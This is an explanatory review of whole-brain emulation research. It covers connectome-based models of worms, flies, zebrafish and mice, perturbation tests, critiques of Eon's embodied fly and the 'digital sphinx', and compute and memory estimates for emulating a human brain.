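Even a perfect recording may not determine the parameters. If a physiologist records A and B and finds that B fires 25 times a second, the version of B with a 20 ms time constant fits the recording. So does a third version, with a 10 ms time constant and a stronger synapse that raises the voltage by 6.5 mV per pulse, because it also reaches the threshold on every fourth pulse. Recording for longer at this input rate will not distinguish the two.

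The physiologist can distinguish them by stimulating A to fire 200 times a second.

| Time constant of B | Rise per pulse | B's spikes per second, A at 100 | B's spikes per second, A at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 5 mV | 25 | 67 |
| 10 ms | 5 mV | 0 | 50 |
| 10 ms | 6.5 mV | 25 | 100 |

The best-known biological case, from Marder's field, is the pyloric rhythm, which drives stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. A small cluster of neurons produces it, with three kinds of neuron firing bursts in a fixed order. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) describes a standard model of the rhythm with three cells, seven inhibitory synapses and nine types of current in each cell. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this kind and found that very different combinations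 of synapse strengths and ion channels gave almost the same rhythm.

Later modelling has confirmed this with tighter limits on the rhythm. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) reports a search for model circuits whose bursts came in the same order and with similar timing. Seven of the circuits' 15 parameters nevertheless varied across more than 94% of their allowed ranges. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that, in general, many settings must produce the same output because a circuit has far more parameters than its output has independent features.

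This is a problem for anyone who hopes to recover the parameters from normal activity. It is less of a problem for connectomics, because a good map would fix some of the values that these modellers left free, such as approximate synapse strengths. How much that helps depends on the circuit. As the title of the 2025 paper states, the rhythm tolerates changes in its synapses better than changes in its cells' own currents, and electron microscopy cannot show those currents.

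Hidden causes are also a problem in larger networks. If an unrecorded neuron drives both C and D, their activity will rise and fall together, and a modeller may wrongly conclude that C drives D. Stimulating C alone would expose the mistake, because D would not respond. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes to measure such causal influences across the fly's brain, and its method gives consistent estimates even when some causes go unrecorded.

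Testing models only on undisturbed brain activity can lead researchers to choose the wrong one. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compares a generic neural network with one that has biological constraints built in, after fitting both to recorded cortical activity. The generic network matched the recordings better on new trials without interference, but did worse than the constrained network when experimenters used light to disturb the neurons.

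### Stimulating a worm one neuron at a time

Randi and colleagues carried out the most thorough perturbation experiment so far. They engineered worms whose neurons responded to a laser pulse and glowed when active. They held each animal still and stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes, while filming the rest. They pooled data from 113 worms, which covered 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and 23,433 (66%) of the possible pairs. In 1,310 of those pairs, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

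The team then predicted the same responses from the connectome, using published wiring, signs estimated from gene expression and standard assumptions about timing. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. Across all pairs, however, the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time (R² below zero, where 1 is perfect). The team then fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding connections missing from the map. The match improved but was still poor.

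Signals outside the synapses explain part of this. The team repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that could not properly release peptides and certain other modulators, and the wiring predicted their responses somewhat better than those of normal worms. In 53 pairs, the second neuron responded in normal worms but not in mutants, so those pairs may communicate without any wired path. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet several types of neuron responded strongly to it when the model predicted they would stay quiet. Some of these signals took effect in less than a second, so modellers cannot treat them only as a slow background influence.

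The experiment has weaknesses. The engineered worms were less healthy than normal ones and crawled at about a seventh of the usual speed. The connectome model may also have failed because its assumptions about timing were wrong. But even without the model, the measurements partly disagree with the wiring diagram, since many neurons with a direct synapse between them showed no measurable effect on each other. It's less clear how far the result applies to other animals, because peptides spread by diffusion, which works well in a millimetre-long worm but may be slower and weaker in a mammal's brain.

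### The fly's motion detectors

The best evidence that a connectome can help predict neural activity comes from the fly's visual system. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a model of its motion-detecting circuits, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). They took the wiring from partial maps of the fly's optic lobe and repeated it across the visual field, much as the real tissue does. They assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties, and that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses. These assumptions left only 734 unknown values.

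The team found those values without recordings of neural activity. They reasoned that the circuit must be able to detect motion, so they showed the model film clips and adjusted the values until a second, small network could compute the motion in each clip from the model's activity. They did this 50 times from different starting points, then compared the ten best models with the results of 26 earlier experimental studies.

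Experimenters already knew whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or to dimming, and the models' median prediction was right for all 32. The models also identified the fly's known motion-detecting cells, T4 and T5, and reproduced much of how those cells work.

The team removed one ingredient at a time to see which mattered. With the wiring intact and the 734 values set at random, the models still predicted the preference for light or dark accurately, but they were poor at predicting the direction of motion to which a cell responds. Trained models also predicted poorly when their map showed only which cell types connect, not which individual neurons do. Merging all the excitatory cell types into one group and all the inhibitory types into another worsened the predictions about as much as setting the values at random. So in this circuit the wiring and signs are enough to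 predict some properties, while predicting others also requires the cell types and training on the task.

The task did not always give a unique answer either. For a cell type called T4c, the 50 models fell into three groups. The cell responded to upward motion in one group, as it does in the fly, to downward motion in another, and had no preference in the third. The average error on the film task was 5.297 in the upward group and 5.316 in the downward group, a difference of less than half a percent. But when the team used the known direction of T4c to select the correct group, the models in that group also had the right settings for two other cell types that feed into T4c.

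Motion detection may be an unusually favourable case. Biologists have studied it for decades and can say what the circuit is for, but nobody can say this as confidently about most circuits in a mouse's cortex. The model also leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulation. Two Stanford neuroscientists, Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin, later compared predictions from connectomes with recordings in the same part of the fly's brain, and told The Transmitter that the two matched well only in outline. The recordings did not support many models' assumption that a neuron with wide branches responds to a wide area of the visual field. Cell types that shared some of their inputs often responded differently.

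### How many neurons must someone record?

If the wiring narrows the possibilities and recordings from a few neurons can identify the right one, a modeller may not need to record every neuron. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) tested this in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, using pairs of simulated networks. One, the "teacher", stood in for a real brain. The other, the "student", had the teacher's exact wiring but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also matched the rest. Two of the teachers used real wiring, one from the circuits that control movement in a fly larva and the other from the circuits that track an adult fly's heading.

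The student predicted the unrecorded neurons well above chance, but failed when the researchers withheld the wiring. The number of recordings needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network. A thousand neurons that all rise and fall together have only one pattern, so a few recordings may be enough, while a thousand that vary independently would need many more.

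*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a longer account of the work, reports that wiring often fails to determine a network's activity even when the network must also perform a particular task. This is consistent with the fly study, where the three groups of T4c models are an example of the same problem, and one measurement resolved it there too.

Lappalainen and colleagues ran a similar test on small networks that classify handwritten digits, and found that wiring alone predicts activity better when connections are sparse. When 10% of the possible connections existed, a model given the wiring but not the connection strengths matched the original's activity with a median correlation of 0.85. At 80%, the correlation fell to 0.38. Adding even rough estimates of the strengths raised it above 0.9 in every case. Real brains are sparsely wired, which is encouraging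 for emulation.

This is the most hopeful result on missing parameters for mammals, because it suggests that recording 1% of a brain might help with the other 99%. The main reason for caution is that a simulated teacher's wiring diagram leaves out only the properties the researchers chose to hide. Real worms also have peptide signals, and when Randi and colleagues fitted the worm's wiring to their measurements, the fit was still poor.

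Zebrafish could provide a test on a real brain. ZAPBench is a public benchmark based on the Harvard, Janelia and Google recording of a single larva, which covers 71,721 neurons over two hours and nine visual conditions. Entrants receive either about four seconds or about four minutes of activity and must predict the next 30 seconds for every neuron. Lueckmann and colleagues held back the last part of eight conditions and all of the ninth for testing, so entrants must also predict activity in a condition their models were not trained on.

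In the first results, most trained models beat simple guesses such as a neuron's recent average. A network that worked directly on the three-dimensional video was the most accurate. Models that used each neuron's activity as a separate series seemed to make little use of information from other neurons, and there was plenty of room for improvement.

None of these first models used the larva's wiring. Once its connectome is finished, modellers can check whether adding it improves the predictions. A high score will not make a model an emulation, because the benchmark is open to models of any design. It also doesn't test whether models can predict the effects of silencing a neuron, and its scans are too slow to test predictions of spike timing.

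### Learning rules

Everything so far concerns fast dynamics, or how neurons respond to each other over milliseconds and seconds while their synapses stay roughly the same. A brain also changes itself, and Adriane Otopalik, a neuroscientist at Janelia, said of this capacity, "To me, that is what makes a brain a brain." Some synapses strengthen or weaken within a second of use. Longer-lasting changes in strength develop over minutes and hours, and neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones over days. Most brain models leave out the slower changes, which makes them frozen-weight emulations. Such a model might behave plausibly for a few minutes, but it could not remember a conversation it had just had.

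Adding plasticity requires a rule for each kind of synapse. One well-known candidate, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, depends on the interval Δt between a spike in the sending neuron and a spike in the receiving one. If the sender fires first, the synapse strengthens by

Δw = A·e^(−Δt/τ₊)

and if the receiver fires first, it weakens by a similar formula. The closer together the spikes, the larger the change. Physiologists have measured curves like this in slices of tissue and in cultured cells, by making two neurons fire at chosen intervals. It is not clear that the same curves hold in a living brain, where spikes arrive irregularly and the effect also depends on dopamine, sleep, stress and the production of new proteins.

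Errors in the learning rules do more lasting damage than errors in voltage. With a time constant of 20 ms, a neuron's leak removes more than 99% of a voltage disturbance within 100 ms, though in a network the effects can spread first. An error in a synapse's strength remains until something changes the synapse again, and every later change builds on it. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules could therefore start out accurate and slowly turn into a different mind. Some drugs can disrupt learning while leaving other abilities working. A person who has taken a benzodiazepine, a common type of sedative, can often still talk and follow instructions but may form few memories of that period.

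Mapping a circuit destroys the tissue, so researchers can measure each synapse only once, either before learning or after it. They therefore cannot find a learning rule at the scale of a circuit in the obvious way, which would be to measure a synapse, record the activity on both sides of it for a day, and measure it again. They can compare averages from trained and untrained animals, but the two groups contain different synapses, and wiring differs between individuals even without training. In a living animal, microscopists can watch a limited number of synapses grow or shrink over days, but they cannot see most of the molecules that control the change. Researchers can measure a few neurons repeatedly in a dish, though the conditions are unlike those in a brain.

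Learning rules are probably much the same across many neurons of one type, and perhaps across individuals. If so, researchers would only need to work them out once for a species and could then apply them to each new map. But a person's memories have to come from the scan of that person's brain.

### Are memories in the structure?

An emulation could recall its original's past without any learning rules if the preserved structure contains the memories and the scan captures the right features of that structure. In *What are memories made of?*, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) surveyed just over 300 neuroscientists about this, including both memory specialists and researchers from other parts of the field.

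About 70% of survey respondents agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of their synapses, rather than through finer molecular detail. The respondents did not agree on exactly which features, or what level of detail, a memory depends on. When asked how likely it was that someone could in principle recover long-term memories from the structure of a well-preserved brain, they gave a median answer of around 40%.

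The two answers are consistent if many respondents think that synaptic strength is essential but doubt that anyone could read it accurately from dead tissue. Both answers are opinions about an experiment that nobody has done, and the people who chose to respond may not be typical of neuroscientists. If the minority who favour molecular detail are right, scanning for memories would require staining many more proteins than scanning for wiring, and would cost far more.

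## How close are existing emulations to the animals they copy?

No existing model does everything its animal does. The best-tested one covers the fly's brain. It has correctly predicted which neurons matter for feeding and grooming, but it can't learn, and its neurons don't fire until someone stimulates it. Nobody has built a complete model of the worm, which has the smallest nervous system of the five species. Zanichelli and colleagues scored published models of different animals from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model scored highly on all ten, and some dimensions were missing from every model.

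### The worm

OpenWorm, an open project, began in 2011 with the aim of simulating *C. elegans* in physical detail. Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018) describe its software in *OpenWorm* as a stack of linked models. Models of ion channels form the bottom layer. A program called c302 uses them to calculate the voltages of neurons and muscles, and another called Sibernetic converts muscle activity into forces that bend a simulated body in fluid or gel. The team then compares the simulated body's movements with videos of real worms.

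The virtual worm can crawl, but unlike a real worm, it doesn't find food by smell, seek a preferred temperature or learn. In the 2018 version, the modellers set the neurons' voltage dynamics by hand, so the crawling is weak evidence about a real worm's brain. Signals also passed only from the neurons to the body, so the model couldn't sense its surroundings or its own posture. Seven years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still described the link as one-way.

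BAAIWorm, published in December 2024, builds on OpenWorm's models of cells and body and adds the missing feedback. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes how the virtual worm senses the concentration of food around it, its neurons respond, some of its 96 muscles contract, and the movement changes what it senses next. The virtual worm zigzags towards food much as a real worm does.

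The neurons in BAAIWorm are far more detailed than point neurons, with many compartments each and 14 types of ion channel across the model. The team checked five model neurons against electrical recordings from single cells, then set the values for the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings, but did not strictly require each synapse to match the transmitter its neuron releases. Some synapses that inhibit in the worm may therefore excite in the model.

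Zanichelli and colleagues compared how strongly pairs of neurons were correlated in the model and in the recordings. They report a mean squared error of 0.076. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a typical pair was off by roughly 0.28, the square root of that error. Predicting new recordings would be harder, since the team had tuned the synapses to reproduce recorded activity.

Sources disagree about how many of the worm's neurons BAAIWorm includes. According to the centre's announcement, the network has all 302, while Zanichelli and colleagues count 136 and list the full network as future work. If they are right, the model has about 45% of the worm's neurons, half of what their definition of a whole brain requires. BAAIWorm's developers also removed synapses, gap junctions or the neurons' branches from the model, and found that this disrupted its activity and made it worse at moving forward.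 The model therefore depends on those parts, but someone would have to repeat the experiments on living worms to learn whether the animal depends on them in the same way.

Simeon and colleagues tried to predict the worm's neural activity without copying its wiring. They trained general-purpose neural networks on pooled calcium recordings from 284 worms, and the best networks were accurate for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, given the rate at which more data improved the predictions, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. Even then the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because nothing inside such a network corresponds to the worm's synapses.

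Modellers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, but for most of that time nobody could measure the values it leaves out. Researchers first used optogenetics in a worm in 2005. Sarma and colleagues found that electrical recordings exist for only a small minority of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm's modellers estimate how the rest behave from related channels in other species. The worm's neurons also shift as its body bends, which makes them hard to follow under a microscope. One large set of recordings from freely moving worms covers about 150 neurons in the head, with fewer than two readings a second.

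As of September 2025, no simulation of the worm included peptide signals either, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have identified 461 pairings of a peptide with a receptor. Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in as many as 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections, so a model that combines one worm's wiring with another's activity is not a copy of any actual worm.

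Some researchers blame the way the work is organised. Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, argued in 2021 that the worm needed its own institute, because no single laboratory has all the necessary skills. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) says a whole-worm model would require several kinds of experiment on the same animal, repeated across many animals. It argues that the tools for mapping, stimulating and recording now work at the scale of the worm's entire nervous system. If so, building a faithful worm model may be mainly a matter of collecting the data, although nobody can be sure until that has been done.

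### A model of the whole fly brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire connectome into a running network of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. As is usual, they assumed that a connection's strength follows from its synapse count and its sign from its predicted neurotransmitter. They took almost all the other values from earlier studies. The only free parameter was the effect of a single synapse.

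A model neuron fires when its voltage rises 7 mV above rest. By the model's equations, one spike arriving through 100 synapses raises the voltage by about 4.3 mV at most, so the neuron needs two such spikes close together, or one through more than 160 synapses.

The model is severely simplified. All its neurons have the same electrical properties, whatever their shape. It has no gap junctions, no long-range peptides, and no hunger or other internal state. Neurons fire only when something stimulates them. When the team made the sugar-sensing neurons on one side fire 200 times a second, only 455 neurons in the whole brain became active, about one in 280. The model arguably falls short of a minimal brain emulation because it barely represents cell types. Its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit.

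In each experiment, the team makes chosen sensory neurons fire and watches which other neurons respond. To test feeding, they stimulated the taste neurons that detect sugar and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. MN9 fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the response depends on the fly's actual wiring.

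Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight of them activated MN9.

Shiu and colleagues also tested the model's predictions on questions that experiments had not yet answered. Biologists had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e helped attract flies to mild salt, but in the model these neurons inhibited MN9. The team used optogenetics to activate them in living flies while offering a weak sugar solution, and the flies extended the proboscis less often, as the model had predicted. The model also correctly predicted that bitter-sensing neurons could block the response to a very sweet solution but Ir94e neurons could not. The team then tested six neurons that the model had identified as necessary for the response to water. Silencing five of them in living flies reduced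 that response.

The team also tested the model on grooming, which uses a separate circuit. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, JO-CE and JO-F, both connect to a neuron called aBN1, which helps trigger grooming. In the model, only JO-CE strongly activated aBN1, although the two groups connect to it through similar numbers of synapses (103 for JO-CE and 78 for JO-F). Calcium imaging in living flies gave the same result. The likely reason is that JO-F neurons also connect to three neurons that seem to inhibit aBN1. Silencing those three in the model let JO-F activate aBN1, but nobody had yet tried this in a fly.

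### What 91% and 95% measure

Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions they could test agreed with their experiments. People also quote 95%, which probably comes from the largest group of those predictions, a screen of 106 cell types in the fly's feeding region. The team activated each type with light in living flies and noted whether the proboscis lifted, then stimulated the same cells in the model and noted whether MN9 fired.

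| | Living fly lifted its proboscis | Living fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a lift | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lift | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%. But most cell types have no effect on the proboscis, so predicting "no lift" every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%. The model's record on lifts is better evidence. It found 10 of the 14 types that cause a lift, and 10 of its 11 lift predictions were correct. Outside the screen, the model was right about 84% of its 58 predictions.

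The 91% and 95% figures are for predictions that mostly concern whether a neuron responds or has an effect, not how often the model behaves like a fly. The predictions cover two circuits that the team chose partly because biologists already knew a lot about them. The team did not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate.

Two of the failures show where the simplifications matter. A cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies, perhaps by inhibiting a second neuron that normally suppresses feeding. In the model that second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. The model also failed on a cell type called Usnea. When the team disabled a gene needed to process peptides in only the Usnea cells, the flies behaved as if those cells had been switched off. Usnea therefore probably relies on peptides, which the model leaves out.

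### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and then eats. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the work as integrating existing models of the brain and body.

The brain is a version of Shiu's model with about 140,000 neurons. The visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues supplies activity for the visual neurons. The body is NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. Touching virtual sugar activates the brain's taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The brain model calculates a response, the body moves for 15 milliseconds, and the new sensory signals go back to the brain.

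Eon's main shortcut is in how the brain controls the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon's model has no nerve cord and uses only a handful of the brain's output neurons. DNa01 and DNa02 steer the fly, and oDN1 sets its forward speed. A few more trigger grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding. The signals from all these neurons go to controllers that engineers had already trained to imitate the movements of real flies.

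Eon compares this to driving, where the positions of the steering wheel and pedals are enough to predict a lot about what a car will do. The comparison is fair if the aim is to study how the brain chooses between actions. But much of what makes the fly in the video look alive is its leg movement, which comes from the controllers. A programmer could probably get a similar video with a few rules that start the grooming controller when there is dust and the feeding controller when there is sugar.

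Eon concedes much of this. Its staff chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects movement. They call the visual activity "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing. A looming object activates escape neurons in the brain model, but the body cannot yet carry out an escape. Eon also warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone can produce the animal's full range of behaviour.

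Critics still objected to the word "uploaded". In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at Janelia, said that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Without published details, he said, nobody could tell whether Eon's model was more accurate than a random one. Shiu partly agreed, telling The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

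Shuffling the connection strengths in Eon's model could settle how much the wiring contributes to the behavior in the video. Shiu's 2024 study included this kind of test, but Eon's account doesn't report one. The wiring would explain little of the behavior if the virtual fly still found its food and groomed when dusty after the shuffle, and some of it if the fly wandered past the food or never groomed.

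### The digital sphinx

Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington responded with a deliberately absurd model. In *The digital sphinx*, a preprint posted about two weeks after Eon's announcement, they connected a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body. Signals from the body entered a network with fixed connections, based on the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*. A separate artificial neural network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The group trained this second network by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards success, until the legs moved like a walking fly's.

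The sphinx learned to walk, but a worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot contain instructions for coordinating six of them. The translator must have learned that coordination. Brunton's group thinks a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's. On this view, the worm network only has to produce a varied enough mix of changing signals for the translator to extract the ones that control the legs. Engineers deliberately use the same method, which they call reservoir computing.

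One of the preprint's reviewers at the journal *eLife* pointed out that the group had not tested that explanation. They could have done so by shuffling the worm's connections or substituting a random network. Another reviewer noted that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so their wiring may contain rhythm-generating circuits that happen to be useful for walking. The approach might also work less well for behaviour without a simple rhythm, such as navigating by sight.

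Even a single walk by the sphinx shows that lifelike walking is not enough to establish that the brain behind it is faithful. How far this applies to Eon's fly depends on how Eon built it. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts together, which would make its fly quite similar to the sphinx. Eon itself describes links set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. In that case, the controllers would still account for the walking, but the brain model might have more influence over when the fly turns, grooms or eats.

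In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the adult fly's connectome as the layout of a neural network, then trained it by deep reinforcement learning to move a simulated fly. The network performed stably on a range of movement tasks. This shows that a network laid out like a fly's brain can learn to control a simulated fly's body. Measuring how much the layout helped requires comparing it with other layouts given the same training.

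In September 2026 programmers began connecting versions of the fly's connectome to video games, including *Minecraft* and *Doom*, and to trading bots. The blog post *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes how one of these projects works. The programmer took the male fly's wiring, dropped connections with fewer than five synapses, and gave each neuron rules much like those in Shiu's model. The remaining 6.3 million connections fit in a file of about 23 megabytes. But flies have no neurons for recognising *Minecraft*'s blocks or pressing its keys, so a programmer has to decide what the brain's inputs and outputs mean. When the character walks up to an apple, those decisions may explain its behaviour as well as the wiring does.

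### Zebrafish and mice

Most models of the larval zebrafish cover one circuit at a time. One that uses real wiring models the circuit that holds the eyes still between movements. This circuit turns the brain's brief command to move the eyes into steady activity that keeps them in their new position. Neurons can sustain activity by exciting one another, so the wiring should matter a great deal. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model accurately predicted the circuit's dynamics, though they regard it as a proof of concept.

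Other teams have connected fish models to simulated bodies and reproduced the optomotor response, in which a larva swims along with a moving scene, helping it hold its place in a current. As with the sphinx, this result calls for caution, because many different circuits could make a body follow moving stripes. Modellers will have a much harder test once they have the connectome of the ZAPBench larva, whose brain activity is already recorded.

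Mouse models are further from emulation, because nobody has a complete wiring diagram to build them from. The most detailed ones cover circuits in the cortex. Modellers can give the neurons realistic shapes and ion channels, but they have to infer many of the connections with an algorithm, which might, for example, connect two types of cell as often as experimenters have found them connected in tissue samples. The resulting circuit may be typical of mice, but it doesn't copy the cortex of any one mouse, so it can't count as a minimal brain emulation.

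The Blue Brain Project modelled a small column of rat cortex in detail, using a large collection of data on ion channels. One of the sphinx's reviewers called Blue Brain a failed mega-project and a warning that adding detail doesn't automatically add insight. That is harsh, but the pyloric rhythm somewhat supports it, since modellers must measure or guess another value for each ion channel they add. Supercomputers have also run networks approaching the size of a human brain, but these are feasibility tests with much simpler neurons.

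### Telling an emulation from a puppet

A third reviewer of the sphinx asked how its makers would have known it was meaningless if they had not built it to be. If they had used a fly's connectome and connected the senses properly, the fly would have walked, but its walk would not have shown whether the brain or the trained parts around it were in control.

One check is to replace the connectome with a shuffled version, a random network or a few written rules, while keeping the body, the controllers and the amount of training the same. The real connectome should do clearly better. The shuffled version should keep some of the connectome's basic features, such as the number of connections each neuron has, because otherwise the real one might do better for a trivial reason.

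Testers can also compare the model with recordings that its builders never used for tuning. The screen of 106 cell types shows that testers need to report how well a simple guess would do on the same data. Good predictions of normal activity are not enough, though, because Simeon's networks can predict the worm's activity for a while without any of its wiring.

Tests that silence or excite neurons are harder to tune a model for in advance, because there are too many to cover them all. The worm has 302 neurons, so there are 302 ways to silence one and 45,451 ways to silence two. Shiu's fly model did well on tests of this kind, but most of them changed one cell type at a time, and often the only measure was a single movement. A stricter test would compare how all the other neurons respond in the model and in the animal. Randi and colleagues measured these responses in the worm, and predictions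 from the wiring matched them poorly.

Some of the most useful tests look for signals in the brain that aren't needed for convincing behavior. A fly tracks the direction it is facing with a ring of neurons. One patch of the ring is active at a time, and this patch, called the head-direction bump, moves around the ring as the fly turns and can persist in the dark. A virtual fly could walk well without one. If a model produced a bump that followed the turns of its virtual body, without being trained to, that would be good evidence that the model works as a fly does. Shiu and colleagues cite an earlier integrate-and-fire model that accurately reproduced the dynamics of this ring, so the test is feasible. Eon doesn't mention a bump in its account of the embodied fly.

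Shiu's model cannot pass a test of learning, because its synapses never change. Even *C. elegans* learns to approach smells it has encountered with food. Testers could pair a smell with food for a worm model and for living worms, then compare how quickly each learns the preference and how long it lasts. They could also reverse the pairing and compare how quickly each unlearns the preference.

Finally, testers should put the model in situations that its builders did not prepare for. A real fly responds differently to the same sugar depending on whether it is hungry, whether it has mated and what has just happened to it. A demonstration with one kind of food in one arena does not show whether the model does the same. Someone other than the modellers should choose the situations after the model is finished, so that the modellers cannot tune it for the test. Eon says it is drafting a framework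 for grading the fidelity of emulations and uploads, and plans to ask for comments on it. Its grades would be more credible if independent laboratories ran the tests.

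## When could a human brain be emulated, and what would running it take?

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, names a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to emulating a human brain. Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle. A detailed 2026 estimate comes to about 20,000 AI chips per emulation, a fifth of the number in Colossus, a cluster built by the company xAI. The computing requirement still matters because it determines how many emulations anyone could afford to run, and how fast.

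### Counting the operations

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take a computer capable of between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is roughly a single addition or multiplication. The range is so wide because researchers did not know, and still do not know, how much biological detail a model needs.

Zanichelli and colleagues show that more detailed neuron models need more computation. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, which also tracks the opening and closing of ion channels, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Modellers can also divide a neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage, and every compartment adds more computation. Simulating individual atoms is infeasible, since even powerful machines can simulate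 only a few microseconds of a single channel's activity.

For a moderately detailed human model, the survey assumes Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments, and synapses that weaken or strengthen for a second or so with use. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo from 2026, works out the total from the survey's data files:

- Neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million FLOP/s = 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
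- Synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 FLOP/s = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

Each synapse takes only 8 operations per step, but the model runs 10,000 steps per simulated second and a human brain has about 2,000 synapses per neuron. The synapses therefore account for 98% of the computation, and the total is 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs 67 × 10¹² FLOP/s on its general-purpose cores. Dividing the FLOP/s needed for the emulation by this figure gives about 209,000 chips. The H100 also has much faster circuits called tensor cores, but they multiply dense tables of numbers, and a brain's connections are too sparse and irregular for an emulation to use them well.

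The estimate depends on the neuron model. If compute rises in proportion to the number of compartments, neurons with 500 compartments each would need 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, twice as much as all the synapses. The synapse count is also uncertain. Schons implies in his essay for Asimov Press that a human neuron has 3,000 to 6,000 synapses, which would make the synaptic total 1.5 to 3 times as large.

The survey's figures for the mouse imply a much lower human total than the one above, probably because they leave out the arithmetic for synapses. A chart caption in the survey gives 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per mouse neuron, and the top of that range is close to the 3.45 million that a neuron takes on its own. Multiplying 4 million by the 86 billion neurons in a human brain gives only 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about a fortieth of the total above. Schons's essay gives 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a mouse, which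 is 50 to 100 times the caption's total. Scaling that estimate by neuron count gives 6 to 12 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a human, close to the memo's figure.

### Why memory is the tighter limit

A chip must fetch a synapse's current state from memory before updating it. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes and the chips read all 170 trillion of them 10,000 times a second, they have to move 27 exabytes (27 × 10¹⁸ bytes) every second. An H100 reads about 3 terabytes a second, so the emulation would need nine million of them. Even if reusing data cut the traffic tenfold, it would need 900,000, more than four times as many as the arithmetic requires.

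This imbalance is getting worse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak computing speed has tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over a decade, these rates compound to about 240-fold for computing, 10-fold for memory and 5-fold for the links.

Most of the traffic is wasteful, because neurons in the cortex spike only one to five times a second on average, and in more than 99.9% of steps nothing arrives at a given synapse. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one go how far its state has decayed since the last one. By the memo's count, this takes about 100 operations per spike. At one spike a second, the synapses need 800 times less arithmetic than if they were updated at every step.

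The whole simulation speeds up much less, by about 44 times, because the program still has to update every neuron at every step. Scattered memory access and messages between chips reduce the gain further, and the memo's final estimate is 10 to 50 times. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the gain also shrinks in densely connected networks where many neurons fire at once.

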